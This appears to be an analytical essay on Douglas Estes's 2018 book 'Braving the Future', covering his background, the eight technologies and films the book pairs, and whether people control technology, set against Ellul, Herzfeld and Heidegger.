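# Douglas Estes's "Braving the Future" (2018): its argument, structure and view of technology

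## Who wrote the book, for whom, and what problem does it start from?

*Braving the Future: Christian Faith in a World of Limitless Tech* is a popular book on technology and Christian belief by Douglas Estes, a New Testament scholar and former pastor. Herald Press published it in October 2018. Estes holds that new technologies are tools, which Christians should learn to use wisely instead of fleeing them or adopting them without thought. He argues that God does not change, however powerful the tools become, so Christians can meet the future with trust. The subtitle's "limitless tech" refers to technology whose power seems to have no limit. Estes discusses eight examples, including artificial intelligence (AI).

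### Estes's work before and after the book

Estes studied chemistry before theology. *Douglas Estes, PhD*, a profile by AI and Faith, an organisation he advises, lists a bachelor's degree in chemistry, two master's degrees from Southeastern Seminary and a doctorate in theology from the University of Nottingham. Roberts (2009), in *SimChurch*, a review of one of Estes's earlier books, reports that he also worked in analytical chemistry and co-wrote two winning proposals for NASA contracts. Most of his scholarship concerns the Gospel of John and the Greek of the New Testament.

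Douglas Estes spent sixteen years in pastoral ministry, according to the biographical note to *Sin and the Cyborg*, his later article on whether technology could free people from sin. In 2009 he was lead pastor of Berryessa Valley Church in San Jose, California, and taught New Testament part-time at Western Seminary (Returned Sheep, *Book Review*, 2009). He told Roberts that the church struggled to find nursery workers and pay its bills, and that the recession had slowed its plans for an educational wing. He later led Trinity Church in Mesa, Arizona, where he was working when Social Media Church interviewed him for *Douglas Estes of SimChurch*.

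While at that church, he wrote *SimChurch: Being the Church in the Virtual World* (2009), his first book on technology. It concerns congregations that meet inside online virtual worlds, rather than churches that stream their Sunday services. Critics said that such congregations were not real churches. Estes (2009) replied in *In Defense of Virtual Church* that "virtual" describes only where a church meets. He argued that people who gather to glorify God are a church whether they meet in a cathedral, in a pub, under a banana tree or in what he called synthetic space. He added that every virtual church he had come across also worked at the physical side of church life, with baptisms, small groups and mission trips.

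Estes brought a worry from those years to *Braving the Future*. He had told Roberts that the church was either absent or far behind when it came to the revolutionary technologies of the twentieth century, and he wondered how the world might differ if a few average churches in Los Angeles had opened a film studio in 1920. Nine years later he gave much the same reason for the new book. In *He Makes Everything Beautiful in Its Time—Including Tech* (2018), a Christianity Today interview with the writer Dorcas Cheng-Tozun, he said Christians should "get ahead of the technology at least a little bit". He thought the first conversations about many recent technologies had started only after their launch.

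By 2018 Estes had left pastoral ministry to teach New Testament and practical theology at South University in Columbia, South Carolina, where he also directed the doctoral programme for ministers. He is now associate professor of religion at New College of Florida, and his research includes the use of AI in biblical interpretation.

Estes's publisher is a less obvious match for the subject. Herald Press is the trade imprint of MennoMedia, an agency of Mennonite Church USA and Mennonite Church Canada. Mennonites belong to the Anabaptist branch of Protestantism, which emphasizes discipleship, community and peace, and the press became known for books on Mennonite and Amish life and for bestselling cookbooks. It also publishes for other Christians. Herald Press' *Who We Are* invites authors from inside and outside the tradition and lists evangelical and mainline Protestants among its readers.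 MennoMedia's *Not so quiet in the land* (2018), a history published a few weeks after Estes's book, describes the aim as "highly readable, practical manuscripts" for a wide Christian readership. *Braving the Future*, a 232-page paperback priced at $16.99, fits that description.

### Transhumanism, the singularity and the image of God

Estes leans on three terms that a reader may not know.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the present limits of the human body and mind, perhaps through drugs, edited genes, implants or, in the most extreme case, copying a mind into a computer. Christianity Today's *Imago Dei Meets Superhuman Potential* describes it as a faith in technology's power to expand human abilities vastly, and names Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the founders of Google among its wealthy adherents. Estes gives the word a stronger sense. In passages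 quoted in Jon Sherwood's *Book Review*, he writes that transhumanists want greater power over their surroundings and also want "to redefine what it means to be human", so that people can rely wholly on themselves. It helps to keep the two senses apart, because not everyone who wants a better prosthetic arm wants to redefine humanity.

The singularity takes its name from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces it to the point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value has shot off towards infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Here the function is the rate of technological progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known advocate, expects an AI that can do everything a human being can by 2029. By 2045, he predicts, people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. He rests this on a "law of accelerating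 returns", by which progress grows exponentially. (Strictly, an exponential curve never reaches infinity at any date. It only gets very steep, so the mathematical name is a loose fit.)

Estes's own definition is close to the mathematical sense. He uses the term for a moment, which may come before long, when "the power of technology approaches the infinite", as quoted in a review for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network. The reviewer defines the term differently, as the theory that AI might become conscious. The two definitions describe different things, since a machine could be enormously powerful without being aware of anything.

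The image of God, or *imago Dei*, is the doctrine that God created human beings in his own image and likeness. Christians take it from the first chapter of Genesis, and Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (2022) notes that Judaism, and in part Islam, hold it too. Estes explained his understanding of it a year before the book, in Christianity Today's *Does ‘The Image of God’ Extend to Robots, Too?* (2017). He wrote that God could have made people simply to serve him, but instead gave them "the ability to relate and love, not just receive commands". In his view, people also naturally want to create because they are made in the likeness of a God who creates. Making technology is therefore part of human purpose, though Estes adds that sinful makers build their own flaws into what they make.

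The doctrine also puts Estes at odds with the transhumanists, because if God has settled what a human being is, nobody is free to redefine it. The essay argues that people find out who they are by looking towards their creator, and that when they look only inward they see an illusion of their own making.

### The argument of the introduction

Estes begins with how societies regard time. Earlier cultures looked to the past for guidance, whereas people in the modern West look to the future and expect it to be better than the present. Estes thinks this confidence comes more from their culture than from evidence.

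Estes counts the gains of the modern age as real, though a pessimist could start from the same point. His example is childhood in Boston in the 1870s. Of every 100 newborns, about 20 died within their first year and at least as many died later in childhood, leaving at most 60. Estes's summary is that not much more than half grew up.

Estes's figure for deaths in the first year agrees with *Watersheds in Infant Mortality* (Alsan and Goldin, 2015), which puts the rate in Massachusetts at around one white infant in five in 1870, against one in sixteen by 1930. A contemporary count is lower. The State Board of Health reported that, of the 514,233 children born in Massachusetts in the fifteen years to 1870, about 14 in every 100 died in their first year and about 26 before they were five, which leaves 74 who reached their fifth birthday. The two totals don't quite measure the same thing, because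 the Board covered the whole state, including the countryside, and stopped at age five, while Estes follows city children to the end of childhood. Still, his figure of 60 survivors in 100 seems to be at the low end of the range. Either count supports his point that parents in the 1870s had to expect the loss of a child, which few parents in rich countries now face.

The example also supports him in a way that the death rates alone do not, since technology caused a good part of the fall. Alsan and Goldin studied the towns around Boston between 1880 and 1915, as the state brought in clean piped water and a shared sewer system. In the fifteen places that got both, infant deaths fell from about 166 per 1,000 births to about 88. The economists attribute 44 percent of that fall, measured on a logarithmic scale, to water and sewers together, which means the two cut infant deaths by a little under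 a quarter. Either one alone did little or nothing, as clean water did not help much where sewage still lay about. The law compelled the towns to join the sewer system and pay for it.

The two steps are compatible because past gains, if real, support the modern expectation of a better future without proving it. Falling child mortality shows that some technologies did great good, but it cannot show that gene editing or intelligent robots will do the same. A person who expects them to, simply because things have always got better, is relying on a habit of mind. Estes, who calls himself a "tech optimist", shares this habit to a degree.

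Estes worries about how fast technology is changing. In MennoMedia's *Should the Church embrace or be wary of technology?* (2018), the news release for the book, he asks what happens once technology moves so fast that the average person cannot keep up. He gives the example of his father, a former NASA engineer who never learned to use a personal computer with a mouse. Estes expects to look just as ignorant compared with his grandchildren.

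The story is well chosen because the father did not lack technical ability. He had worked at the front edge of one technology, and the next one still left him behind. The story is weak evidence that change is speeding up, since it concerns only one man, and a steady rate of change would also leave some people behind by the end of a long life. But Estes's argument works without Kurzweil's curve. It requires only that new technology arrives faster than people, and churches in particular, learn how to think about it. No church opened a film studio in 1920, which is an example of this from a slower century.

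Estes describes how this lag affects Christians in a later passage that Sherwood quotes. He writes that a casual reading of the Bible was once enough for many situations, but the faster the world changes, the harder it becomes to "extrapolate biblical truths into daily situations", so Christians have to interpret the text more precisely and study it harder. For example, a reader can apply what the Bible says about honesty or care for the sick to a hospital without much trouble. But the Bible doesn't discuss choosing a child's eye colour, so the reader has to reason from what it teaches about parents, children and creation, which takes more steps and leaves more room for error.

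In the Christianity Today interview, Estes cited new signs that time was short. He said that since he had finished writing, American airports had begun to use facial recognition and a Japanese manufacturer had shown a robot that could install drywall. But he also said that society would absorb biohacking (people altering their own bodies with technology) as it had absorbed everything before it. These remarks are slightly in tension. Perhaps he means that societies eventually adjust, but individuals and congregations can be lost before that happens, which would fit the story about his father.

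Estes raises both practical questions and questions about belief. Ted Lewis gives examples of both in *The new gods of technology*, his review for Mennonite World Review. How many hours should children spend in interactive games? What does it mean for tiny electronic devices to blend into a human brain? If computers come to seem all-knowing, all-powerful and present everywhere, what happens to belief in a God whom Christians describe in those words? Do people direct their technology, or does it direct them? Lewis treats the last question as a key issue in the book.

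### The reader Estes has in mind

Estes writes for churchgoers who have no training in theology or engineering. He tells them they have already encountered transhumanism, even if the word is new to them, because it is "one of the main ingredients baked into the cake of Hollywood movies", and he names *X-Men* and *Transcendence* as examples. He usually introduces a subject through films. Lewis likes this method because a film can show how a technology works and reveal what viewers already assume about it. He recommends the book as a starting point for people who have heard of transhumanism and the singularity but are not sure what they mean. The reviewer for Canadian Mennonite found another author's book on the same topics deeper, but credits Estes with an easy style and more detail on the technologies.

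The publisher's material is less useful as evidence. Herald Press prints thirteen endorsements, all warm, and several come from people connected to Estes. Rebecca Randall was science editor at Christianity Today, for which he wrote regularly. Cheng-Tozun, who interviewed him there, also endorsed the book. Todd Wilson chaired the Center for Pastor Theologians, where Estes belonged to a fellowship. In his advance praise on the *Braving the Future* (2018) page of NetGalley, a site that offers early copies to reviewers, Wilson admits that he "can't wait to get my hands on" the book. On the publisher's page that line is gone, and Wilson now says the book "offers penetrating insights". The list does show whom the press hoped to reach, since it ranges from a Southern Baptist provost to a Jesuit editor.

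Sherwood, who writes on faith in the twenty-first century, gives the fullest description of the book's audience. He calls it a popular work for "the average Christian" and refers readers who want an academic treatment to Jacob Shatzer's *Transhumanism and the Image of God* and Craig Gay's *Modern Technology and the Human Future*. He recommends the book to young parents, Christians starting careers in science and technology, and retired people who teach the faith to others. He most values the book's account of transhumanism as a creed of self-reliance that leaves no need for God.

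Sherwood finds the book "incredibly accessible", but he thinks Estes could have made the connections clearer for people who are not at ease with technology, some of whom may dismiss the book as doomsday science fiction. He does not blame the films for this, but they may well add to the risk. The reader most like Estes's father, one who has never used a virtual reality headset and meets the subject through a Hollywood plot, has little way of knowing which parts already exist.

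## Which technologies does the book cover, and how is each chapter built?

Estes devotes a chapter to each of eight technologies and pairs each technology with a science fiction film. The chapters follow the order of the list in MennoMedia's news release.

| Chapter | Technology | Film | What happens in the film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Virtual reality | *Ready Player One* (2018) | People escape a ruined world by spending their days in a simulated one |
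| 2 | Autonomous machines | *Real Steel* (2011) | Robots have replaced human boxers in the ring |
| 3 | Gene editing | *Jurassic World* (2015) | A theme park's scientists design a new dinosaur, which escapes |
| 4 | Artificial intelligence | *Passengers* (2016) | A starship's computers cannot make sense of a fault that has never happened before |
| 5 | Brain-computer interfaces | *Marjorie Prime* (2017) | Holograms of dead relatives repeat a family's memories to the living |
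| 6 | Intelligent robots | *Robot & Frank* (2012) | A care robot helps an old thief with dementia to steal |
| 7 | Nanotechnology | *Transcendence* (2014) | A scientist's mind, copied into computers, heals and controls people with microscopic machines |
| 8 | Cybernetics | *Self/less* (2015) | A dying billionaire moves his mind into a younger man's body |

### The technologies and their films

Virtual reality surrounds the user with a computer-made scene. The user wears a headset with a screen inside, and the picture changes as the head turns. The Center for Faith and Culture gives the example of standing inside the film *Braveheart*, with the Scottish army on the left and the English on the right. The film *Ready Player One* is based on a 2011 novel by Ernest Cline. Splice Today's *The Future Is Now* (2018) describes the novel's future as a worse version of the present, though it has better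 headsets. The plot raises the question of whether people with a pleasant simulated life will still look after the real world.

Cline said he wanted to explore the "limitless application" of virtual reality, a phrase close to Estes's subtitle. A book for church leaders from Moody Publishers quotes the remark and disagrees, arguing that any new technology may look boundless when the public first meets it, but that long use reveals its limits. This is a fair caution about the phrase "limitless tech" in general.

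The second and sixth chapters cover two related subjects, autonomous machines and intelligent robots. An autonomous machine does a job without a person steering it, as a self-driving car does. An intelligent robot can also work among people and do many different tasks. *Real Steel* is about a former boxer in a sport where robots have replaced human fighters, so it raises the question of what happens to people when machines take their work. Most of its robots fight by remote control, which makes them less autonomous than a self-driving car. Estes also connects robots with work in his Christianity Today interview, where he says the drywall robot will affect "the whole issue of work". In *Robot & Frank*, a son buys a robot to look after his father. The father grows fond of it, although it tells him it is not a person. The robot helps him pick locks because its programming does not distinguish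 lawful hobbies from crimes.

Gene editing changes the DNA of living cells. The best-known method is CRISPR, which Christianity Today (2017) compares to the find-and-replace function because it finds a stretch of genetic material, removes it and puts another in its place. Scientists showed in 2013 that it could edit living human cells in a fraction of the time and cost of earlier methods. In *Jurassic World*, scientists combine the genes of several animals because the park's owners want a more frightening attraction. The problem is harder with humans, because parents may have better motives than the park's owners. The Christianity Today article asks readers whether they would raise a future child's intelligence if doctors guaranteed the result, and whether they would undo the mutation behind Down syndrome.

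Artificial intelligence means software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence. In *Passengers*, a man wakes from hibernation 90 years too early, and the ship's computers cannot detect that his pod has failed. His only company is Arthur, an android bartender who is pleasant to talk to but later gives away the man's worst secret without meaning to. Both machines handle their routines well but go wrong when someone's life or happiness is at stake.

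Nanotechnology builds things at the scale of molecules, measured in billionths of a metre. "Cybernetics" originally meant the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Estes seems to use it for joining human bodies to machines, since Canadian Mennonite's *Should we fear the future of technology?* lists "cyborgs" rather than "cybernetics" among the book's topics. The last two films are about escaping death. Christianity Today's *A Creepy Alternative to Resurrection*, an essay on a film whose hero, Will, lives on in a network of machines, questions whether this would make anyone more moral and rejects the transhumanist hope that technology can permanently "fix" human nature. In *Self/less*, the billionaire's escape harms somebody else, because his new body belonged to a husband and father who may have sold himself to pay for his daughter's medical treatment.

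The films fit the moral questions better than the engineering, and some of the pairings are loose. *Transcendence* would have suited the chapter on AI at least as well as the one it is paired with, and no character in *Self/less* has machine parts.

### The usual pattern of a chapter

After the film, a chapter usually covers what the technology already does, what it may do later and what it falsely promises. Estes then contrasts that false promise with an attribute of God. This outline comes mainly from Chris, a Goodreads reader and friend of Estes, so it needs checking against other accounts.

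Sherwood and Lewis both confirm that the book uses films. A second reader on Goodreads, Taylor Barkley, thought the conclusion of each chapter was the best part and found new biblical ideas about technology there.

Sherwood quotes a passage from page 47 that shows the last two steps in Estes's own words. Estes writes that with each new invention, from Tylenol to virtual reality, culture whispers "You've got everything you need." He connects this promise of self-sufficiency with aseity, the doctrine that God exists from himself and depends on nothing else. If only God is self-sufficient, no invention can make people self-sufficient. So the contrast Chris describes does appear in the book.

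The chapters are less neatly divided than Estes suggests. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer agrees that each chapter covers a single technology, but says that the applications overlap because Estes relates every technology to redemption and to God's aseity, unlimited power and complete knowledge. A table matching eight technologies to eight attributes would therefore be misleading.

Because the pattern puts the present before the future, it should help the readers who Sherwood feared might dismiss the book as science fiction. Estes saw the same danger, saying on the podcast episode *Can Christians Affirm Transhumanism?* that Christians' biggest misunderstanding of transhumanism is to think of it as "just science fiction", and he mentioned *Captain America*. In his endorsement on the publisher's page, W. David O. Taylor, a theologian at Fuller Seminary, says he thinks science fiction is driven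 by fear, including the fear that people will lose control of their lives to their own inventions. If he is right, one reason to open with a film despite the risk of dismissal is that it brings out the fear that the end of the chapter is meant to answer.

The final step works best when it corrects a mistaken belief. Someone who expects gene editing to remove all suffering may need to hear that only God can do that. But a drywall installer who loses his job to a robot has a different problem, which he would have even if nobody expected anything godlike from the robot.

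### The chapter on brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface carries signals between a brain and a machine. Christianity Today's *Neural Implants* (2024) describes the version from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, as tiny electrodes in the brain that can connect people to computers and AI. The electrodes pick up nerve cell activity, and software translates it into the movement the person intends and moves a cursor on a screen.

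*Marjorie Prime* goes well beyond this. Marjorie is 85 and has early Alzheimer's disease. Her family hires a service that provides a hologram of her dead husband at the age she prefers to remember him. The hologram learns the family's stories from the people who talk to it and retells them when she forgets. After Marjorie dies, her daughter talks to a hologram of Marjorie.

According to Canadian Mennonite, Estes seems intrigued by the idea of saving a person's character on a computer, and he wishes he had his grandparents' memories stored electronically instead of only their photographs.

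A store of memories would be a record, like a very detailed diary, while a saved character would go on answering new questions. A grieving family could start to treat that character as the person. Estes's wish about his grandparents could be met with just the record, which seems harmless and would be valuable to almost any family.

The film does a good job of showing that even a record has problems. Marjorie asks the hologram to improve some of her stories so that the prettier version will become her memory. For years, the family avoids talking about her son's suicide. A grandchild who inherited such an archive would get what the relatives chose to put in it, as with a photograph album. A device that copied memories directly from the brain would avoid the family's editing, but people also alter their memories by recalling them. Reading someone's memories of her wedding would also be much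 harder than detecting that she wants to move a cursor.

If the chapter follows Chris's outline, it goes on to a false promise and an attribute of God. The obvious guess is that Estes rejects the promise that a stored mind saves a person from being lost, and answers that God knows and remembers everyone completely. None of the reviewers reports which attribute he uses here.

The film has come closer to reality now that companies offer chatbots that use recordings and old messages to imitate a dead relative. Like the holograms in the film, these chatbots depend on AI and on what families supply, and they don't require implants.

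### From the nearest technology to the most distant

Sherwood says that the chapters run from the nearest technology, virtual reality, to the furthest, cybernetics, which he expects to remain far off. Estes may not have meant the order as a forecast. When Christianity Today asked him how soon a robot would install drywall, he answered cautiously that it would not be tomorrow, but that people who thought it was generations away were mistaken. The order is still worth comparing with what has happened since.

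Virtual reality belongs at the front. The podcast Voices of VR notes that it has been off the research firm Gartner's yearly chart of emerging technologies since 2018, the year Estes's book came out, because it had become an established market. Companies still release new headsets, such as Samsung's Galaxy XR, which went on sale in October 2025 for $1,799. But virtual reality's early arrival did not make it important in most people's lives, and far fewer people own a headset than a phone.

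Self-driving cars also now operate in some cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, announced in May 2025 that it had provided more than ten million paid rides without a human driver.

In November 2018, soon after the book came out, a scientist in China announced the birth of two babies whose genes he said he had altered when they were embryos, as Tabletalk (2023) recounts. Medical gene editing has since advanced mainly by changing patients' cells in ways that their children do not inherit. In May 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare and dangerous metabolic disease. They used a gene-editing drug that researchers had designed for his mutation.

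The fifth and sixth chapters are in roughly the right place too. Christianity Today (2025) described Neuralink's implants as helping people with paralysis to communicate and to control devices remotely. This medical use is real but reaches few people. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot that does household chores. 1X planned to have a human operator guide Neo remotely through chores it had not learned, help that the robot in *Robot & Frank* does not need.

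The end of the list holds up less well, because "nanotechnology" and "cybernetics" each cover both existing products and distant speculation. The Covid vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, which a vast number of people have received, use a form of nanotechnology, tiny fat particles that carry the genetic instructions. The same kind of particle carried the gene-editing drug into KJ Muldoon's liver, so a technology from the seventh chapter made possible a treatment from the third. Cybernetics is older than the book. *Christianity Today* mentions Neil Harbisson, who was born colour-blind and in 2004 received an antenna in his skull that turns colours into vibrations he can hear. Microscopic machines that rebuild a body, as in *Transcendence*, and minds that move between bodies remain fiction.

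The discussion paper on transhumanism by ISCAST (2025), an Australian organisation concerned with science and Christianity, covers similar material but puts current and future technologies in separate chapters. The chapter on current technologies separates those that restore a lost ability from those that enhance a healthy person. This arrangement avoids classifying all of cybernetics as near or far, but Estes's lets a reader who wants to know about brain implants find their present and future in one place.

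AI, which Estes put fourth, behind gene editing, is the largest exception to the order. Soon after publication, the reviewer for The Gospel Coalition objected that AI was already used in advanced prosthetic limbs, military drones and decisions on home loans. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four years after the book, and by October 2025 the company reported 800 million weekly users. No other technology in the book has spread so fast. The film sets Arthur's easy conversation on a starship in the distant future, but people could have similar conversations on ordinary phones about three years before 1X took its first orders for Neo.

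Moving AI elsewhere in the list would not have solved the problem, because other technologies in the book depend on it. AI steers the cars in the second chapter and the robots in the sixth, and it interprets the brain signals in the fifth. Improvements in AI therefore bring several of the other technologies closer to reality at once.

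## Does technology control people, and what should Christians do about it?

Estes thinks people control technology, although he doesn't expect them to control it well. In his interview with Christianity Today, he describes a continuum between two philosophies of technology. The instrumental view treats technologies as tools whose effects depend on how people choose to use them. The determinist view holds that a technology, once it is out in the world, changes people, has effects that nobody can control and eventually forces people to use it. Estes is near the instrumental end and believes that many Christian thinkers are nearer the determinist end.

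### Why Estes calls technology a tool

Estes argues that a technology has only the power people give it by using it, so a robot that nobody switches on changes nothing. He also argues on moral grounds that people "cannot release personal responsibility from the equation". If a machine leaves its owner no choice, it is hard to blame the owner for what he does with it.

The moral reason explains why a Christian would want the instrumental view to be true, but it isn't evidence for it. A moderate determinist can still hold people responsible for how they use technology. For example, a teenager whose friends all use a social network is under heavy pressure to join, but she is still responsible for what she posts.

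J. David Stark ties tools to responsibility in a different way in *40 Bible Passages about AI* (2026), which Estes co-edited. He distinguishes using AI as a tool from consulting it as an oracle, and says only the first is compatible with people's responsibility before God. His view implies that people have to keep treating AI as a tool and can slip out of the habit.

According to the reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, Estes denies on pages 39 and 40 that technology is an active agent with the power to form culture and mould human choices. But technology could shape culture and choices without being an agent, as a river shapes where people build their towns. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld takes this view in *Theology and Technology*, granting that technology has no will of its own but holding that it still shapes how people use power. She counts roads, fuel supplies and traffic rules as part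 of the technology of the car. A driver who decides for herself whether to turn the key probably still did not choose how far her house is from the nearest shop.

Estes adds that both views try to explain how technology affects people and are not ways of using it. So someone who holds either view can be optimistic or pessimistic about technology. Kurzweil, for example, is close to being a determinist, since his law of accelerating returns leaves people little to decide, and he is delighted by that prospect.

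### The drywall robot

Estes uses the example of a robot that installs drywall. On the instrumental view, a homeowner can choose whether to use the robot. Prices and social pressure influence him, but he makes the decision. If he reprograms the robot to steal, the theft is also his decision.

On the determinist view, the homeowner has a real choice only at the beginning. Estes does not spell out the steps, but they could be as follows. Robots work more cheaply, so builders buy them. Human installers find less work and leave the trade, and few young people learn it. Manufacturers start making boards that suit the robots but are too heavy for one person to lift. Eventually, a homeowner who wants a wall repaired has to use a robot because nothing else is available.

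Everyone in this story chooses freely at each step, yet the homeowner ends up without a choice. The instrumental view describes each decision well, but the result fits the determinist view. Estes looks mainly at the individual decisions. He says the determining factor is "what I choose to do with the robot myself", which leaves out the combined effect of everyone else's choices.

Estes also says that the world will keep moving forward whether Christians like it or not. This sounds like determinism, but it fits the instrumental view if he means that one believer cannot stop the rest of society from choosing a technology.

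### Facial recognition and the unfree society

Cheng-Tozun, the interviewer, raised the harder case of facial recognition in airports, where passengers have little say over the cameras. Estes replied that a person could stop flying, but he called that answer too simple. In a democracy, he said, enough people could decide they do not want the technology and have it limited or set aside. His example was airport body scanners, which changed a little after a public outcry.

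The example supports only the modest claim that the public won some control over how the government used the scanners. After the protests, officers saw a generic outline of a body instead of a revealing image of the passenger, but the scanners stayed in use.

Estes then conceded that all this is much harder in a less free society, such as China. This gives little support to determinism. A camera that a government uses to track its citizens is still a tool, and the officials who use it are responsible for what they do. If anything, the example fits the instrumental view, since the same camera has different effects under different governments.

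The concession is more of a problem for Estes's claim that technology is "at our disposal". It is at the disposal of whoever runs it, and the person on camera may have no say. Ian Barbour's position in *Views of Technology* deals with this better. He rejects the views of technology as a liberator and as a threat, treats it as an instrument of power, and considers how a society builds and uses each technology. Estes could accept this position without changing much of his own.

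Estes's remedy requires a free society, but facial recognition can make a society less free, for example by letting the police identify everyone at a protest. If citizens wait too long, the technology may already have weakened their ability to restrain it. This does not prove determinism, but it is a strong reason to start arguing early, as Estes wants.

### Why his optimism is conditional

Estes is hopeful because technology amplifies what people do, so people who want to heal can heal more. But he also believes that people naturally want to rebel against God's goodness, and that technology amplifies this desire too. He expects people to misuse every new technology, and he says that some of the first uses of technology in Genesis served neither people nor God. Herzfeld finds a more mixed record in the same chapters. The new skills of the city end in confusion at Babel, but the ark, also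 a technology, saves Noah's family and the animals.

Amplification alone does not justify optimism. If a technology doubles both the good and the harm that people do, it also doubles the gap between them, so a world with more harm than good gets worse. Estes's optimism also rests on a religious premise. Technology is good only when it amplifies what is good, and he says that good comes only from honouring God. He hopes for what people could do with technology if they honoured God, but he does not predict that most will. The fall in child deaths since the 1870s gives him some historical support, since societies with many faults still put clean water to good use.

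Technologies also differ in what they amplify. A vaccine is far better at preventing disease than at causing it, while a nerve gas has hardly any use except killing. The designers of such technologies have settled much of the moral question before any user makes a choice. An instrumentalist can accept this, because designers are also people making choices, but it means that engineers and companies carry more of the responsibility than the example of the homeowner suggests.

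### What Estes advises

Estes wants Christians to start discussing a technology before it arrives. He also wants them to think about its consequences, according to The Gospel Coalition's reviewer, who cites pages 77 and 78. The reviewer takes these to include sinful and dehumanizing uses, and admits that nobody can foresee all of them.

For example, if a church is considering robots for its housebound members, the congregation could ask before buying one who would visit less often once the robot was there. Asking this while people still visit is easier than reviving the visits after they have stopped. The drawback of early discussion is that people know least about a technology before they use it. A church that discussed chatbots in 2018 would have had to guess at most of what later mattered.

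Estes says a Christian who has prayed about a technology and decided against it has the freedom in Christ to abstain. He sets a higher standard for resistance. In a sentence quoted by Lewis, he says Christians should make sure they are "resisting because it is wrong, not just because we are uncomfortable". The word "just" is important because people may first notice a wrong through discomfort. On reflection, a woman who is uneasy about a chatbot that imitates her dead mother may realise that it is deceiving her children, while one who is uneasy about an insulin pump may find that it is only unfamiliar.

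Someone who thinks technologies are only tools (an instrumentalist) can, strictly speaking, condemn only their uses. Mitchell East, a minister in Oklahoma, argues that some technologies may be intrinsically evil or dangerous, and that Christians must refuse to use these at all instead of trying to redeem them (East, 2025). In practice the two positions often lead to the same choice, since an instrumentalist would also refuse a tool with only bad uses. They would differ on a technology that has some good uses but that East judged to be evil in itself.

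Estes's comparison with missionaries is the weakest part of his advice. He says that missionaries overseas would waste their time debating the culture, so they work with it to point people towards Christ. Cheng-Tozun asked whether Christians should also help shape their culture. Estes said yes, and called this one of the main reasons he wrote the book. Perhaps he means the comparison for individual believers, who cannot stop what society is doing, and the early discussion for churches and citizens acting together.

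Even on that reading, the comparison is misleading. A missionary is a guest in another country, whereas Estes's American readers vote in their own and buy, and sometimes build, the technology in question. Missionaries also haven't always avoided debate. William Carey, a Baptist missionary in Bengal, campaigned for years against the burning of widows, which the British governor-general banned in 1829. Estes's own answer about airport cameras requires citizens to argue for a change in their culture until it happens.

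### Is the book about courage?

The title suggests that readers fear the future, and the publisher's material is more explicit. Herald Press promises that Estes will help readers choose "trust in God over fearful retreat", and Taylor's endorsement sums up the message as "Do not be afraid."

Estes's introduction describes modern Westerners as confident about the future rather than fearful. His rule about resistance mentions discomfort, which is milder than fear, and the main point he wants readers to remember is that God does not change. Trust is clearly his own theme, but the contrast between courage and fear seems to come more from the people who marketed and endorsed the book. The exception is the word "braving" in the title, which may or may not have been his choice.

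The two are consistent if society as a whole is confident while many churchgoers are uneasy. Lewis reads the book this way and says Estes recognises that most Christians are deeply uncomfortable about the changes ahead. But readers who share the general confidence are more likely to adopt a technology without thinking, and telling them to be brave will not help with that.

Some of the promotional language also conflicts with the instrumental view, because a tool does not reign over people or disciple them. The publisher writes of a future of "technological reign", and the theologian Joshua Chatraw, in his endorsement, describes "how technology is discipling us".

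### Ellul's objection

Lewis was struck that the book never engages Jacques Ellul, whom he calls the most prominent Christian thinker to write about modern technology. He guesses that Estes found Ellul too pessimistic. Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, published his main work on the subject in 1954, and it appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*.

Ellul writes about "technique", which covers more than machines. Bob on Books' *Questioning Technology with Jacques Ellul*, a review of a 2025 essay collection, gives his definition as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. A sales script or a hospital's scheduling system can therefore be technique, just as a robot is.

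The danger comes from the standard of efficiency. Once people know the most efficient method, every other method looks like waste. A firm that keeps a slower one loses customers, and a manager who defends it has trouble explaining why. People still make decisions, but they can justify fewer of them. In a passage Herzfeld quotes, Ellul concludes that a technical means "always conceals in itself a finality which cannot be evaded", whatever purpose people give it. By "finality" he means an end built into the means. The homeowner only wants a wall, but with the robot he also gets a way of building in which speed and cost matter most and an installer's skill matters little.

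Herzfeld adds the example of Henry David Thoreau, who could choose not to ride the railway near his cabin at Walden Pond but could not restore the place to what it was before the tracks. She concludes that people cannot avoid some technologies once society has adopted them.

An instrumentalist can answer that societies sometimes refuse an available technology. Herzfeld herself reports that governments have pressed for a general moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit. Ellul could reply that such a ban lasts only until a competitor breaks it. The instrumentalist can also argue that people decide what counts as efficient. Jennifer Karns Alexander, in an essay described by Bob on Books, observes that AI's efficiencies push burdens onto other parts of society. If people counted those burdens, they might judge a different method more efficient.

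Ellul was also less of a determinist than his reputation suggests. In his foreword to the American edition, he wrote that his predictions would become inevitable only if people gave up their responsibilities and made no stand. Estes could agree with that, but he treats freedom as the usual condition and compulsion as the exception, while Ellul thinks people will go where technique takes them unless they make a deliberate effort not to. Estes mentions market and social pressure in the robot example but doesn't say how strong it would have to be before a choice stopped being free, which he would need to do to answer Ellul.

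### Heidegger and Culp

In a later essay, "Why We Get Technology Wrong", Estes argues that Christian scholarship on technology falls short because it has uncritically accepted the ideas of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. The essay is the fourth chapter of *Technē*, a 2022 collection that came out of a 2019 conference of the Center for Pastor Theologians, according to Verbum's page for the book. Most of the other contributors are more cautious about technology than Estes is.

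Heidegger attacked the instrumental view. As Philosophy Now's *Heidegger and Faulkner Against Modern Technology* explains, he thought people are "unfree and chained to technology" whether they welcome it or reject it, and that treating it as a means to an end blinds them to its essence. In Herzfeld's summary, people with a technological outlook see everything as something to organise, improve or use. They see a forest, for example, only as timber.

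Estes is right that Christians who borrow this conclusion should also defend the argument for it. But rejecting Heidegger does not answer Ellul, who argues from how the demand for efficiency works in institutions, without relying on a theory about the essence of technology.

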